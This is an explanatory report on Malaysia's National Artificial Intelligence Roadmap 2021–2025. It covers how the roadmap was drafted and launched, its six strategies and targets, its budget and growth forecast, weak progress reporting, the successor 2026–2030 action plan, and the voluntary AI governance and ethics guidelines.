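# Malaysia's science ministers and the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021–2025

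## How the roadmap was drafted and launched under two ministers

The Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021–2025, or AI-Rmap, is Malaysia's first national plan for artificial intelligence (AI). Its six strategies cover governance, research, digital infrastructure, talent, public awareness and building an "innovation ecosystem", and it proposes 11 applied projects in fields from palm oil to public services. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) commissioned the plan, paid for the drafting and led its implementation. A team at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia (UTM), a public university, did most of the drafting between December 2020 and March 2021. The ministry launched the roadmap on 9 August 2022, after both the minister and the prime minister had changed.

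### The ministry and its ministers

Khairy Jamaluddin became science minister on 10 March 2020 in the cabinet of Muhyiddin Yassin, who had become prime minister that month after the previous coalition collapsed. Khairy's term ended when Muhyiddin lost his majority and resigned on 16 August 2021. Under the next prime minister, Ismail Sabri Yaakob, Khairy swapped posts with the health minister, Adham Baba, who became science minister on 30 August 2021. Adham stayed until 24 November 2022, when Anwar Ibrahim became prime minister after a general election. Anwar announced his cabinet on 2 December, as Paul Tan's Automotive News (2022) reported, and Chang Lih Kang took over the science ministry the next day.

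Chang still appears to hold the post in December 2026. Xinhua's *Malaysia prioritizes high-skill workforce as it eyes high-tech sector, says official* (2026) quoted Chang as minister on 10 November. A week later, after the transport minister resigned, Anwar saw no need to reshuffle the cabinet, according to Malaysiakini's *Govt remains stable, cabinet reshuffle not needed* (2026). On 2 December, CNA's *Malaysia’s king orders Anthony Loke to continue as transport minister* (2026) reported that the king had ordered the transport minister to stay on.

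Khairy was in charge for about seven and a half of the roadmap's 60 months, Adham for 15 and Chang for 37. Most of the delivery therefore fell to Chang, who had neither commissioned nor launched the plan. The drafters had foreseen this kind of difficulty, and MOSTI's *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025 (AI-RMAP)* (2021) lists among its conditions for success a coordinating body that would "transcend any leadership and political changes within the government".

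The roadmap also had to fit existing policies. The National Policy on Science, Technology and Innovation 2021–2030, known by its Malay initials DSTIN, aims to make Malaysia a high-technology nation by 2030. One of its targets is to raise research and development spending to 3.5% of GDP by that year, from a level that the roadmap put at 1.08% at the time. The 10-10 Malaysia Science, Technology, Innovation and Economy framework (10-10 MySTIE) matches ten fields of science and technology with ten "socioeconomic drivers", which range from energy to agriculture and forestry. The roadmap uses those ten drivers as its list of sectors with a demand for AI.

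The Asia Society, a New York-based policy and cultural organisation, counted seven documents that the drafters took into account, including an industrial policy, a digital economy blueprint and a foresight study looking ahead to 2050. It also described the roadmap as an extension of an unreleased National AI Framework by the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation (MDEC), a government agency. The Asia Society called the number of Malaysian technology policies "boggling" and saw economic development as their common aim.

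### Three months of online drafting

The ministry's National Science and Research Council funded the project with a research grant of RM400,000, according to *UTM Experts Entrusted by MOSTI to Develop the National Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an announcement by Rose Alinda Alias and Marlia Puteh, two members of the drafting team. By comparison, the finished roadmap budgets RM3.5 million for international networking alone. Alias, a UTM professor of information systems, led the project. The team also included AI specialists Ali Selamat and Salwani Mohd Daud, policy specialist Aini Suzana Ariffin and communications specialist Puteh, all from UTM, and three consultants from outside the university. The project was to start on 1 December 2020 and last three months.

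The team drafted the roadmap during the COVID-19 pandemic and held every meeting online. It gathered views through a virtual conference, focus groups, interviews and a survey, then presented the draft at a virtual town hall. The organising idea was the "quadruple helix", the roadmap's term for cooperation among government, academia, industry and society. The drafters called the plan a "living document", to be kept online and revised as comments came in.

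The acknowledgements list more than a hundred organisations as participants or survey respondents, including the customs department, the pineapple industry board, Intel, Nvidia, Visa and most of the country's public universities. Society, the fourth part of the roadmap's quadruple helix, had much less representation, mainly from groups of practitioners and enthusiasts such as Women in AI and local user groups for the programming tools R and TensorFlow. The acknowledgements name no trade union, consumer association or human rights group, although individual members of the public may have attended the town hall. The Asia Society warned that people outside the quadruple helix would need to check any guidelines on public-sector AI for bias.

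The town hall took place on 15 March 2021, about two weeks after the three months ended. By then the plan's outline was settled. *Town Hall Plan towards National Artificial Intelligence*, a short note from AIBIG, an AI institute at Universiti Malaysia Kelantan, described six strategies while the ministry was still developing the plan, and the published version also has six.

### The 2021 survey

The team's main original evidence was a survey of organisations, which drew 173 valid responses: 77 from companies, 66 from government bodies, 24 from academia and 6 from others. The survey had no separate category for society. The questions covered budgets, AI adoption, governance, infrastructure and data, talent, research, and the obstacles organisations faced. The team compared only the public and private sectors because the other groups were too small.

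On talent, respondents gave their current number of specialists and the number they wanted by 2025.

| Role | Headcount in 2021 | Target for 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | 201 | 432 | 115% |
| Data analyst | 149 | 339 | 128% |
| Software engineer (AI-related work) | 114 | 259 | 127% |
| Data engineer | 94 | 263 | 180% |
| Product engineer (AI applications) | 70 | 205 | 193% |
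| AI architect | 40 | 171 | 328% |

The rows add up to 668 people in 2021 and 1,669 in 2025, two and a half times as many. The 2021 total is low, averaging fewer than four such specialists per organisation if all 173 organisations answered the question. Respondents rated a shortage of candidates as their biggest hiring problem, followed closely by too small a hiring budget.

Most organisations reported plenty of storage, bandwidth and computing power, which MOSTI took as a sign of good readiness for AI, but their use of it lagged well behind. On average across a range of data and infrastructure activities, 31% of respondents had done nothing, 28% were at an initial stage, 25% had partly implemented them and 16% had fully implemented them. Only 11.3% had fully adopted predictive analytics, the listed activity closest to AI, and 40.6% had not begun. More than a third had no policy or mechanism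 for sharing data with other organisations. That matters because the plan centres on consortia that pool data, and respondents ranked access to relevant data first among the things that would promote AI research.

Budgets showed a similar gap, with organisations giving fairly high priority to technology and infrastructure that could support AI but setting aside less for AI projects themselves. Public bodies trailed private companies in most aspects of research and hiring, and were well behind in some aspects of funding.

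Organisations that answer a ministry's questionnaire about AI probably care more about the subject than most, so the survey is unlikely to represent the country as a whole, including the 875,000 small businesses that the roadmap wanted to move to cloud computing. The headcount targets reflect what respondents hoped for early in the decade, before chatbots such as ChatGPT changed what many employers meant by AI skills. The drafters conceded that the survey had limitations and left the detailed statistics to a separate report.

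### The authors and their employers

The published roadmap lists 12 authors. Nine were from UTM, one was from a university in Saudi Arabia, and two, Dzaharudin Mansor and Amir Aznan Razelan, were from industry.

Dzaharudin was national technology officer of Microsoft Malaysia and took part as the representative of PIKOM, the national association of technology companies, as Alias and Puteh explained when the project began. The roadmap's author list gives only the PIKOM affiliation. Microsoft is listed separately among the contributing organisations, and a passage on AI in Malaysian industry describes its charitable AI programme and credits it with enforcing ethical practice throughout the company. The roadmap's account of how ready Malaysian businesses were for AI relies partly on a 2018 study that Microsoft commissioned from the research firm IDC. The study surveyed 100 business leaders and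 100 workers and placed Malaysia behind the Asia-Pacific average on all six of its measures. The roadmap also recommends very large "hyper-scale" cloud services as the preferred infrastructure. Microsoft sells these, but so do the competitors named alongside it, including Amazon, Google, Alibaba and a partnership of Telekom Malaysia and Huawei.

Amir Razelan was chief executive of Seeloz, a Silicon Valley company with Malaysian roots that sells AI software for supply chains. MOSTI's roadmap gives this affiliation in its list of authors. Its survey of Malaysian industry calls Seeloz "an emerging global leader in Supply Chain Automation" and credits it with the world's first product of its kind. The roadmap makes AI in supply chains the national focus, and four of its 11 proposed projects address supply-chain problems.

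The roadmap justifies that focus by the structure of the economy. Malaysia depends on manufacturing, plantations, trade, logistics and retail, and has two of Southeast Asia's top five ports, while other countries had publicly focused their AI efforts on fields such as defence, energy and health care. A drafting team with no link to Seeloz could have reached the same conclusion. But an executive of Seeloz, a supply-chain AI company, helped write the roadmap, which praises the company and puts its line of business at the centre of national policy, and this is relevant to any assessment of the choice of focus.

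### From town hall to launch

The roadmap was launched seventeen months after the town hall. Its acknowledgements name Khairy as minister, but Adham signed the foreword, which therefore dates from 30 August 2021 at the earliest, more than five months after the town hall. The copyright year is 2021, so the text was probably finished in the last four months of that year.

In October 2021 Adham said that the ministry was developing 17 technology roadmaps, including one for AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MOSTI National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025*, an entry in an online tracker of technology regulation, says the ministry adopted the plan on 1 December 2021. The different dates given for the roadmap thus refer to different events. Drafting ended in March 2021, the ministry adopted the plan in December, and the public launch followed in August 2022.

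The roadmap the ministry published looks like an adapted set of slides. The page on governance still contains a presenter's script. The text on international networking refers to a numbered table with a proposed budget, but the table that follows has no budget column. The drafters had evidently prepared a fuller version with costs, and the ministry released a shorter one.

Adham launched the AI roadmap in Kuala Lumpur on 9 August 2022 together with four others, on electrical and electronic technology, blockchain, advanced materials and robotics. A press release from the science ministry (MOSTI), *Strategi Pelan Hala Tuju Teknologi Bagi Membangunkan Ekosistem, Inovasi dan Keupayaan Pengkomersialan* (2022), presented the five as a way to turn Malaysia from a user of technology into a developer of it and to reduce its reliance on foreign technology and labour. AI was a small part of the launch.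 The report by the national news agency Bernama, *MOSTI launches five Technology Roadmaps* (2022), devotes one sentence to Adham's remarks on AI and a paragraph to those on electronics, which he credited with more than 500,000 jobs.

The press release gives no reason for the delay. The change of government in August 2021 must have caused some of it, since a new minister had to take on a draft that a predecessor had commissioned. The ministry's decision to launch the roadmaps in batches may have caused more. All five roadmaps start in 2021, so all five were late, which suggests that the delay came from the ministry's general timetable rather than a dispute about AI.

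But the delay hurt the AI plan more than most of the others. The roadmaps for electronics, advanced materials and robotics run to 2030, so the late launch used up about a sixth of their time. The AI and blockchain roadmaps run only to 2025, and nearly a third of their time, more than 19 of 60 months, had passed by the launch on 9 August 2022.

The AI roadmap divides its activities into three periods, or "horizons", whose years vary by strategy. For governance and research, the first horizon was 2021–2022, so less than five months of it remained after the launch. For digital infrastructure and the innovation ecosystem, it was 2021 alone and had ended more than seven months before Adham presented the plan to the public. The tasks for that year included a baseline study of cloud computing and the founding of a Malaysia AI Alliance to bring together the four groups in the quadruple helix.

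## The six strategies, their targets and how delivery was measured

The roadmap's vision is a Malaysia where AI improves jobs, makes the economy more competitive, encourages new businesses and raises people's well-being. MOSTI's narrower goal was to have a self-sustaining "AI innovation ecosystem" by 2025, meaning a network of companies, universities, public agencies and specialists that would keep producing AI applications. The ministry planned to achieve this through the six strategies, which are divided into 22 initiatives, most with numerical targets.

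### Research, infrastructure, skills and awareness

The governance strategy was to supply the rules and a coordinating unit. The other five contain the largest targets.

| Strategy | Main lead bodies | Selected targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Research | MOSTI, with the higher education and trade ministries | 10 AI centres of excellence in national research institutes; 20 postgraduate scholarships; 20 postdoctoral fellowships |
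| 3. Digital infrastructure | SME Corp (the small-business agency) and the communications regulator | 80% of organisations, or 875,000 small businesses, using the cloud for AI; internet access for every household |
| 4. Talent | Education, higher education and human resources ministries; Malaysia Productivity Corporation | 200,000 "future AI talents" from programmes for children and teenagers; 87,500 educators competent in AI; 50,000 workers and 133,000 technicians and skilled labourers reskilled |
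| 5. Awareness and adoption | MOSTI, MDEC and SME Corp | 8,000 people at awareness programmes; 2,000 small firms receiving incentives; 50 universities with a five-star AI rating |
| 6. Innovation ecosystem | MOSTI | 11 consortia within a year; 11 applied projects delivered; a regional centre for AI in supply chains |

Some research targets are modest, such as the eight scholarships and fellowships to be awarded nationwide each year. MOSTI also planned a "policy sandbox", a special set of rules under which researchers could use very large cloud services and share data while protecting privacy.

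The cloud target was far more ambitious. In the drafters' survey, 19.5% of organisations had fully implemented cloud storage. SME Corp was to help raise the share to 80%, mainly through incentives, and two studies would measure adoption.

The main scheme for workers was an online reskilling platform called AI-RUS. It would start with people in the sectors that AI was most likely to disrupt, then add job matching, mentoring, courses for managers and on-site training for technicians. The drafters wanted 500,000 employees to register but expected only 5,000 active users a month, or 1% of those registered. Other schemes offered visas to foreign experts and to Malaysian specialists abroad. Childcare and home working were meant to help 10,000 people, especially women, return to AI jobs.

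The awareness campaign called for a podcast, a YouTube item and a Twitter post every week for five years, 260 of each, partly to reduce fear of AI. Most of the targets for talent and awareness were numbers of people trained, events held or awards given, so officials could have met nearly all of them without learning whether the training helped anyone.

The document is also inconsistent in places. The text on awareness sets a target of 600 trained researchers by 2025, but the accompanying table has 640. The overview lists government data-sharing guidelines, which also appear in the governance strategy, as the fifth research initiative, but the detailed pages list research funding instead. More seriously, the talent strategy follows the same years as governance and research, but the awareness strategy uses two different sets of dates for its horizons. The dates for its adoption half are 2021–2022,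 2022–2023 and 2024–2025, so 2022 falls in two horizons, and anyone reviewing progress at the end of that year would first have had to decide what was due.

### AI-Catalyst and the 11 projects

AI-Catalyst was the centre of the plan. The drafters called it an "AI factory". It would exist only online and host 11 consortia, each of which would build one national project. Companies would lead the consortia and work with universities, public agencies and community groups. The partners were to pool their data and scarce AI specialists.

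MOSTI would first set up a small administration to handle agreements between the partners. The AI Coordination and Implementation Unit (AI-CIU, the proposed top government body on AI) or a similar unit would then decide how to form the consortia. Each project would have 50 terabytes of storage a year for shared data and standard legal agreements on using the data. AI-Catalyst was to support itself by 2024–2025.

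All 11 consortia were due by the end of 2021, the roadmap's first year. The other project deadlines depended on this one, which had passed before the launch.

Four of the projects are in health care, three in education and two in agriculture, with one each in public transport and public services. The first concerns the palm oil supply chain, which runs from plantations through mills, refineries and food manufacturers before the oil reaches shops or is exported. The drafters proposed an "autonomous procurement and inventory management system". Such software determines when to order supplies and how much stock to hold at each stage. They aimed to raise profits and reduce inefficiency but set no figure for either.

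The sixth project, on distributing COVID-19 vaccines, had more exact targets. It was to cut spending on supplies by 20% and logistics costs by 40%. Officials would set goals in a "control tower", and an AI model would work within the limits of the supply chain to order doses and restock warehouses and vaccination sites. People who registered would wait in a queue until the system cleared them for an appointment. The software would run on top of the existing systems, so the health service would not have to replace them. But the first results from any of the projects were due in 2022–2023, probably too late for the mass vaccination campaign that began in 2021.

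Both projects use the same type of supply-chain software. One of the roadmap's authors belonged to Seeloz, a company whose business is also this type of software. Seven of the 11 projects are outside supply chains, the field in which the roadmap proposes Malaysia should lead the world.

The second agricultural project was a response to the shortage of plantation labour. It combined a driverless vehicle for collecting palm fruit, drones, a central monitoring system and an exoskeleton to lighten harvesters' work. In health care, the drafters also proposed preventive care for heart disease, automated analysis of eye images to prevent blindness, and 3D-printed moulds for patients awaiting cleft surgery. The transport project would plan maintenance and repairs, and the public services project would automate routine office work.

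One of the three education projects would personalise lessons, and another would mark examination scripts. The third would match graduates with jobs, using assessments of their values, behaviour and emotional stability as well as their qualifications. Its stated objective is nearly identical to the one for personalised lessons and does not mention employment, so it cannot be used to judge whether the project worked.

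### A small budget for a large plan

The budget for strategy 6 was RM60.4 million. Ten of the projects were to share RM50 million, an average of RM5 million each for work such as the plantation project, which included a vehicle, drones, an exoskeleton and a monitoring system. Half of this money was to come from MOSTI's Malaysia Grand Challenge fund and half from a scheme that matches government grants with industry money. MAMPU, the government's administrative modernisation unit, would pay for the project in public services.

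The strategy had RM3.5 million for international networking and RM6.9 million over five years for everything else, including AI-Catalyst's administration, the national alliance, a directory of experts and the regional supply-chain centre. MOSTI planned to ring-fence RM10 million for research in 2021–2022 and another RM15 million in 2023–2024.

Later budgets for AI were much larger. The 2025 federal budget gave RM50 million to AI education, according to *Malaysia lays roadmap for regional AI hub*, a page from MIDA, the national investment agency. Ten of the roadmap's projects were to share the same amount over five years. The 2026 budget included RM2 billion for a "sovereign AI cloud", as The Star's *Malaysia's AI journey* (2025) reported, which was 33 times the budget for strategy 6. The comparison is loose because computing infrastructure costs much more than pilot projects, but the roadmap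 was a plan for national transformation with the budget of a mid-sized grant programme.

### What "30% growth" means

The drafters took their economic forecast from a 2018 simulation that used data from the consultancy McKinsey. The simulation put Malaysia's baseline growth at about 4.4% a year and the extra growth from AI at 1.2 percentage points. MOSTI described this as 30% more growth and made that the roadmap's minimum target, although 1.2 is 27% of 4.4. The increase would be 30% with a baseline of 4.0%, a rate the drafters said Malaysia was no longer reaching after COVID-19.

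The rounding matters less than the difference between a growth rate and the size of an economy. After five years of 4.4% growth an economy is 24.0% larger than at the start, and after five years of 5.6% growth it is 31.3% larger. The gain from AI is the ratio between the two:

(1.056 ÷ 1.044)⁵ ≈ 1.059

Output would therefore be about 5.9% higher with AI than without it. At these rates, the gap would take about 23 years to reach 30%.

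Later official statements blurred the distinction. In October 2024 the deputy science minister, Mohammad Yusof Apdal, told parliament that under the roadmap AI should bring "a 30 per cent increase in gross domestic product (GDP) estimates", according to Bernama's *Malaysia's AI Roadmap 2021-2025 Achieves 63 Pct Completion Milestone* (2024). Most listeners would take that to mean an economy 30% larger, which is about five times the gain the roadmap's figures imply after five years.

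The drafters had proposed an annual study of AI's economic impact to test the forecast and measure the roadmap's progress. Mohammad Yusof told parliament that AI's specific contribution was hard to determine because so many industries use the technology, and he offered an international ranking as a measure of progress instead.

### Sixty-three per cent complete

Ku Abd Rahman Ku Ismail, an opposition member, asked how far the government had carried out the roadmap. Mohammad Yusof replied that it had carried out 63% by the third quarter of 2024, across more than 24 action plans supervised by the National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee.

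The work was behind schedule at the end of September 2024 if measured against the roadmap's official period, three-quarters of which had passed. It was exactly on schedule if measured from the launch in August 2022, because 63% of the time from then to the end of 2025 had passed.

The percentage is harder to interpret. The "more than 24" action plans match neither the roadmap's 22 initiatives nor its activities, which number far more than 24, with 12 in strategy 6 alone. The committee must have worked from a different list. Bernama's report of the answer does not explain how officials decided that an item was complete, or whether setting up a committee counted as much as retraining 50,000 workers. The figure measures activity and gives little information about results. It also leaves out the last 15 months, which began with more than a third of the work unfinished.

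Mohammad Yusof cited the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Malaysia rose from 29th in 2022 to 23rd in 2023, which the deputy minister attributed to the gradual rollout of AI initiatives. But the roadmap put Malaysia 28th in the 2020 index, so part of the rise only reversed an earlier fall. Malaysia was 24th in the 2024 index, according to The Star's *Malaysia sets sights on regional AI leadership with 2026-2030 action plan* (2025). That is a small net gain of four places in four years, and a country's rank also depends on what other governments do.

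In April 2026, after the plan had ended, Malaysia's national contact point added the roadmap to a policy database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The entry, OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap (AI‑Rmap)* (2026), lists the AI-CIU, performance indicators for each initiative and annual economic assessments as the means of monitoring, but gives no findings from any of them. It also describes the AI-CIU as "proposed", so it is doubtful that the unit was monitoring anything.

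There is even less evidence on AI-Catalyst. Neither it nor any of the 11 projects appears in the list of national AI milestones published by the National AI Office (NAIO), which the government set up under the Ministry of Digital in December 2024. The roadmap's launch in August 2022 is followed on the list by two launches in May 2024, one of them a Malaysia Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The name resembles the roadmap's consortia and planned national alliance, but nothing on the list connects them. Some of the 11 projects may have gone ahead as ordinary research grants, which a list of launches would not include, so their absence is only weak evidence that they failed.

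### Training programmes and the target for children

The skills targets are easier to compare with later statements, the most awkward of which concerns the target for children. In August 2026 Chang attended the opening of the Lumina AI School, a private school in Ipoh. Chang said the government was concentrating on people aged 18 to 40 and had no specific programmes yet to expose younger children to AI, robotics and similar technologies, according to The Star's *Govt focusing on tech skills for those aged 18 to 40* (2026). The newspaper's follow-up, *Govt futureproofing nation with youth AI skills* (2026), put this more mildly, describing skills initiatives as "largely focused" on that age group. Chang argued more broadly that Malaysia should develop talent from a young age.

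Taken literally, the first version conflicts with the ministry's own work. Three weeks earlier, MOSTI's press release *Malaysia Techlympics 2026 kembali perkasa bakat STI negara melalui AI* (2026) had promoted a national technology competition for people aged 6 to 30, which the ministry has run since 2022. The 2026 edition included AI and robotics, introduced a learning platform for AI agents, and was expected to draw 1.8 million participants.

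Chang may have meant that there was no dedicated course, as opposed to contests and outreach. The competition's total also covers subjects from drones to forensics, so it does not measure how many children learned about AI. But the roadmap had called for a dedicated programme for children and teenagers, under the Ministry of Education, to help produce 200,000 "future AI talents". If the science minister could not point to such a programme seven months after the plan ended, it probably never ran on the intended scale.

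MOSTI's own courses for older people were small compared with the roadmap's targets. TechTRP's *MOSTI Launches ‘AI 4 Belia’ for Malaysian Youth in Tanjung Malim* (2024) reported that the ministry's AI 4 Belia programme for young people drew 100 participants at its first stop in October 2024. The Sun's *Penang AI Education Hub targets 3,000 participants* reported that Chang wanted 3,000 participants in the country's first AI education hub by 2025.

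The largest training effort, AI for My Future, was not part of the roadmap. The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that this programme with Microsoft aimed to teach nearly 800,000 Malaysians through interactive modules (The Sun, *Malaysia aims for regional AI leadership with 2026-2030 action plan*). That is nearly 16 times the roadmap's target of 50,000 reskilled workers, but completing an online module takes much less work than retraining for a new job. Malaysia could thus have exceeded the roadmap's headline targets through outside programmes while the planned ones stayed small.

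### The National AI Action Plan 2026–2030

By mid-2024 the roadmap was out of date. Generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, had "necessitated a refresh", according to MIDA's *Charting a cohesive national strategy for AI* (2024). The drafters had intended to revise their "living document" continually, but in the end the government had NAIO rather than MOSTI write a new plan.

The new plan was also late. In October 2025 Gobind expected to table it that December, according to Mohd Shaharuddin's *National Artificial Intelligence Action Plan 2026-2030 To Be Tabled In December* (2025). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched it in July 2026, almost seven months into its five-year term. AI Malaysia, a permanent state corporation that is to carry out the plan, was introduced at the same event, according to MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026).

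NAIO's fact sheet *National AI Action Plan 2026* describes 28 initiatives. Half cover individual sectors such as health care and manufacturing, and half cover shared needs such as talent, data and computing power. The targets include 300,000 to 500,000 new AI-related jobs and a place in the world's top 10 for AI readiness by 2030. NAIO expects AI to add 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points to annual growth, worth roughly RM13 billion to RM20 billion a year. The upper figure matches the roadmap's forecast, but the fact sheet doesn't convert it to 30%.

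Neither the fact sheet nor the National AI Office's consultation draft of late 2025, *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan 2030*, includes results from the roadmap. The draft gives the rise of generative AI, geopolitical change and heavier spending by neighbouring countries as reasons for a new plan. It warns that Malaysia could lose talent and foreign investment without an updated roadmap. The OECD's summary of the final plan describes a move "from building readiness to delivering results", which suggests that the earlier work was mainly preparation.

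Gobind presented the plan as a switch to a "whole-of-nation approach", which GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* contrasted with earlier "siloed efforts by the government". The 2021 roadmap had also criticised silos and proposed a "whole-of-nation approach". The consultation draft is firmer on delivery in some respects, calling for a secretariat with real authority, a dashboard of performance indicators, secured funding for the first sector projects, and tangible results from six initial projects within 18 months.

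## What became of the governance proposals

The first of the roadmap's six strategies was about organisation. Malaysia had no central body to coordinate AI, and most agencies planned and ran their AI projects separately, which MOSTI said wasted money and staff. In the drafters' 2021 survey, 58.2% of organisations had no regulations or ethical framework for AI. The strategy's five initiatives were a coordinating unit, a digital platform for consultation, cybersecurity rules, ethical principles, and guidelines for sharing government data. MOSTI published the ethical guidelines roughly on schedule. It does not appear to have set up the coordinating unit, and the Ministry of Digital later took over coordination.

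### The AI-CIU and the bodies that replaced it

The roadmap proposed an AI Coordination and Implementation Unit (AI-CIU) that would settle all AI issues in the country and answer directly to the science minister. Its first task would be to form a foresight committee to look out for new technologies and argue for policies. The committee's members would come from MOSTI's foresight division, MIGHT (a government-linked technology think tank), other ministries, universities, industry and the public, and could change with the agenda. On the committee's advice, the unit would set up temporary committees on subjects such as research or AI ethics and law.

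The unit was supposed to survive changes of minister and government, but the roadmap put it under a single minister. To settle disputes, it would have had to overrule ministries that did not answer to MOSTI, and the roadmap does not explain what authority would have allowed this.

The roadmap also gives no date for setting up the unit. The initiative is called "Establishing AI Coordination and Implementation Unit", but none of the steps or targets on its detailed page concerns the unit, so officials could have met every target without creating the AI-CIU. The page covers a review of laws and incentives, technical standards, an investment fund policy, a risk management system and the conversion of Technology Park Malaysia into a "National AI Park".

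The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) probably never created the body that the roadmap's drafters wanted to oversee all AI matters in the country, since the OECD still described it as "proposed" in its entry on the roadmap after the plan had ended. MOSTI instead set up the National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee (NBAIC) to coordinate and monitor the roadmap, according to the International Science Council (2025), which cites a 2022 document. The committee had a smaller job, since it oversaw only one AI plan, and it also had to deal with blockchain.

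There is also little record of the digital platform, which was meant to collect the country's AI policies, let all four parts of the quadruple helix advise the expert committees, and track problems that citizens raised. The platform should have been well advanced between August 2022 and May 2024, a period for which NAIO lists no milestones.

Coordination then moved to the Ministry of Digital. The cabinet approved the National AI Office (NAIO) on 28 August 2024, according to W.Media's *Malaysia’s National AI Office to be empowered on July 28* (2026). MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Launches National AI Office (NAIO)* (2024) reported that Anwar opened it on 12 December. Less than 13 months of the roadmap then remained. The office's seven tasks included a code of ethics and a regulatory framework, which both overlapped with strategy 1.

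AI Malaysia, a state corporation, replaced NAIO under the same ministry on 28 July 2026. It lists six functions: strategy and foresight, carrying out the national action plan, governance, international partnerships, building national capability, and a safety institute. Most of these resemble the work planned for the AI-CIU. The board first met on 11 September and approved a charter and temporary limits on its authority, according to Astro Awani's *Tadbir urus AI perlu pacu, bukan halang inovasi* (2026).

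Malaysia got a permanent coordinating body almost seven months after the roadmap ended. Because the body is a corporation with its own board, it may survive a change of minister better than a ministry committee would. But it belongs to one ministry, and a later government could move the work again, as the current one did.

### The seven principles and where they came from

MOSTI kept all seven of the roadmap's principles for responsible AI in the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE), which it published in 2024. The table compares the roadmap's explanation of each principle with the AIGE's, as the law firm LHAG summarised it in *Insight into Malaysia’s Newly Launched AI Governance & Ethics Guidelines*.

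| Principle | Roadmap, 2021 | AIGE, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Same recommendation for people with similar symptoms, finances or qualifications | No bias or discrimination against the intended users |
| Reliability, safety and control | Safe and consistent operation, even in unexpected conditions | The same, with controlled access and protection in critical situations |
| Privacy and security | Compliance with privacy law and protection of personal data | Resistance to tampering by unauthorised parties |
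| Inclusiveness | Benefits for everyone, including disabled people and minorities | No unequal access that could deepen social divisions |
| Transparency | Openness about how organisations use people's data, and the risks | Disclosure of AI's role in decisions, its training data and known biases, and a way to challenge decisions |
| Accountability | Responsibility for those who design and deploy AI, with internal review boards as an aid | Responsibility for developers, owners and operators |
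| Human benefit and happiness | Promotion of human well-being | Respect for human values, with room for people to intervene |

The transparency principle changed most. In the roadmap, it mainly concerns personal data, while in the AIGE it covers the whole decision, including how developers check the quality of their data and maintain the system. The AIGE's accountability principle calls for compliance with "AI Acts", although Malaysia had no such act in 2024 and still has none.

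Six of the roadmap's seven principles match the six that Microsoft publishes for its own AI work: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. The names differ only in that the roadmap adds "control" to reliability and safety. Microsoft's national technology officer was a consultant on the drafting team, but the roadmap's explanation of the principles does not mention the company. Most AI ethics codes include fairness and accountability, so the matching names do not prove that the drafters copied Microsoft's list.

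The drafters named MDEC's unreleased National AI Framework as a source for the seventh principle, human benefit and happiness. One of the framework's five goals for AI in Malaysia was to "solve people's problems to improve quality of life". The drafters wanted a national ethics charter to include human happiness partly to serve that goal.

### From the planned code to the 2024 guidelines

The draft that the team presented in March 2021 included a timetable, reproduced by the Asia Society, for a code of ethics. In 2021–2022 officials would study foreign codes, write a draft and set up a centre for data ethics. In 2023–2024 they would hold a national discussion, then finish and distribute the code. The published roadmap kept the study and the code and added two international conferences, but dropped the centre from its targets.

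MDEC was supposed to lead this work, but MOSTI produced the guidelines. Shortly before the launch, Chang said the ministry had been working on them since the previous year, according to TechNode Global. By that account, work began in 2023, after the period planned for studying and drafting. MOSTI still launched the AIGE on 20 September 2024, within the period planned for finishing the code.

Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof presented the guidelines partly as a response to AI impersonation, where something "sounds like me, looks like me but it is not me", according to The Star's *Govt to launch AI code of ethics, says Fadillah* (2024). He also called them "a regulatory measure". Digital minister Gobind said at the launch that they would be important once NAIO started work, according to Twentytwo13's *New AI governance and ethics guidelines necessary to build cyber trust*.

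The AIGE is for users, policymakers and public agencies, and developers and suppliers. Many users may not know that a product contains AI. Under the AIGE, they should be able to find out what data a system collects, object to uses they have not agreed to, request deletion of their data and seek redress as a group. Policymakers and public agencies get a framework for writing rules that encourage AI and prevent its misuse. Developers and suppliers should use representative data, explain their systems' decisions, test for accuracy, collect user feedback and keep monitoring after release. Each industry may adapt the principles to its own work.

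The AIGE is guidance from a ministry, is not backed by an act of parliament, and carries no penalties. Chang told reporters that it was "not legally binding" and that it gave industry a set of "dos and don'ts".

A bank might train an AI system on its past loans to score new applicants. If few of those loans went to people in rural districts, the system might give a rural applicant a lower score than a city applicant with the same income and debts. The roadmap also uses loan applications to illustrate fairness. Under the AIGE, the developer should check whether the data represents all likely applicants, correct any bias before release and keep watching for it afterwards. The bank should tell applicants that AI plays a part in the decision, disclose known biases in the data and let them challenge the result. A member of staff should be able to step in.

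If the bank does none of this, it faces no penalty under the AIGE. The applicant can complain but cannot use the guidelines to make the bank explain the score or reconsider it. Other laws still apply, including the Personal Data Protection Act, but that act governs how the bank handles the applicant's data, not whether the score is fair. An applicant to a government loan scheme would have even less protection because, as the Asia Society pointed out, the act does not cover the government.

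Critics raised this problem straight away. According to The Star's *Expert* (2024), Azree Nazri of Universiti Putra Malaysia, president of the Artificial Intelligence Society Malaysia, called the AIGE a strong framework but argued that limiting it to government bodies would reduce its effect, because private companies do most AI development. Azree suggested tax breaks, grants and recognition for companies that adopted it. The guidelines do cover private developers, so a more accurate objection is that companies had little to gain by following them and nothing to lose by ignoring them. CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* complained that the guidelines "never made anyone legally responsible for anything".

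LHAG expected the AIGE to become the basis of future laws and advised businesses to adopt it early so that those laws would be easier to comply with.

The government has responded to the lack of enforcement by preparing a law, but it has also issued more voluntary guidance. NAIO developed an AI Code of Ethics (AICE) to help organisations apply the seven principles when they design and use AI. AI Malaysia has taken over the code, and its official page, *Voluntary Artificial Intelligence (AI) Code Of Ethics (AICE)*, describes it as "non-binding". In September 2026, AI Malaysia argued that governance should help responsible innovation and give businesses and public bodies the confidence to use AI.

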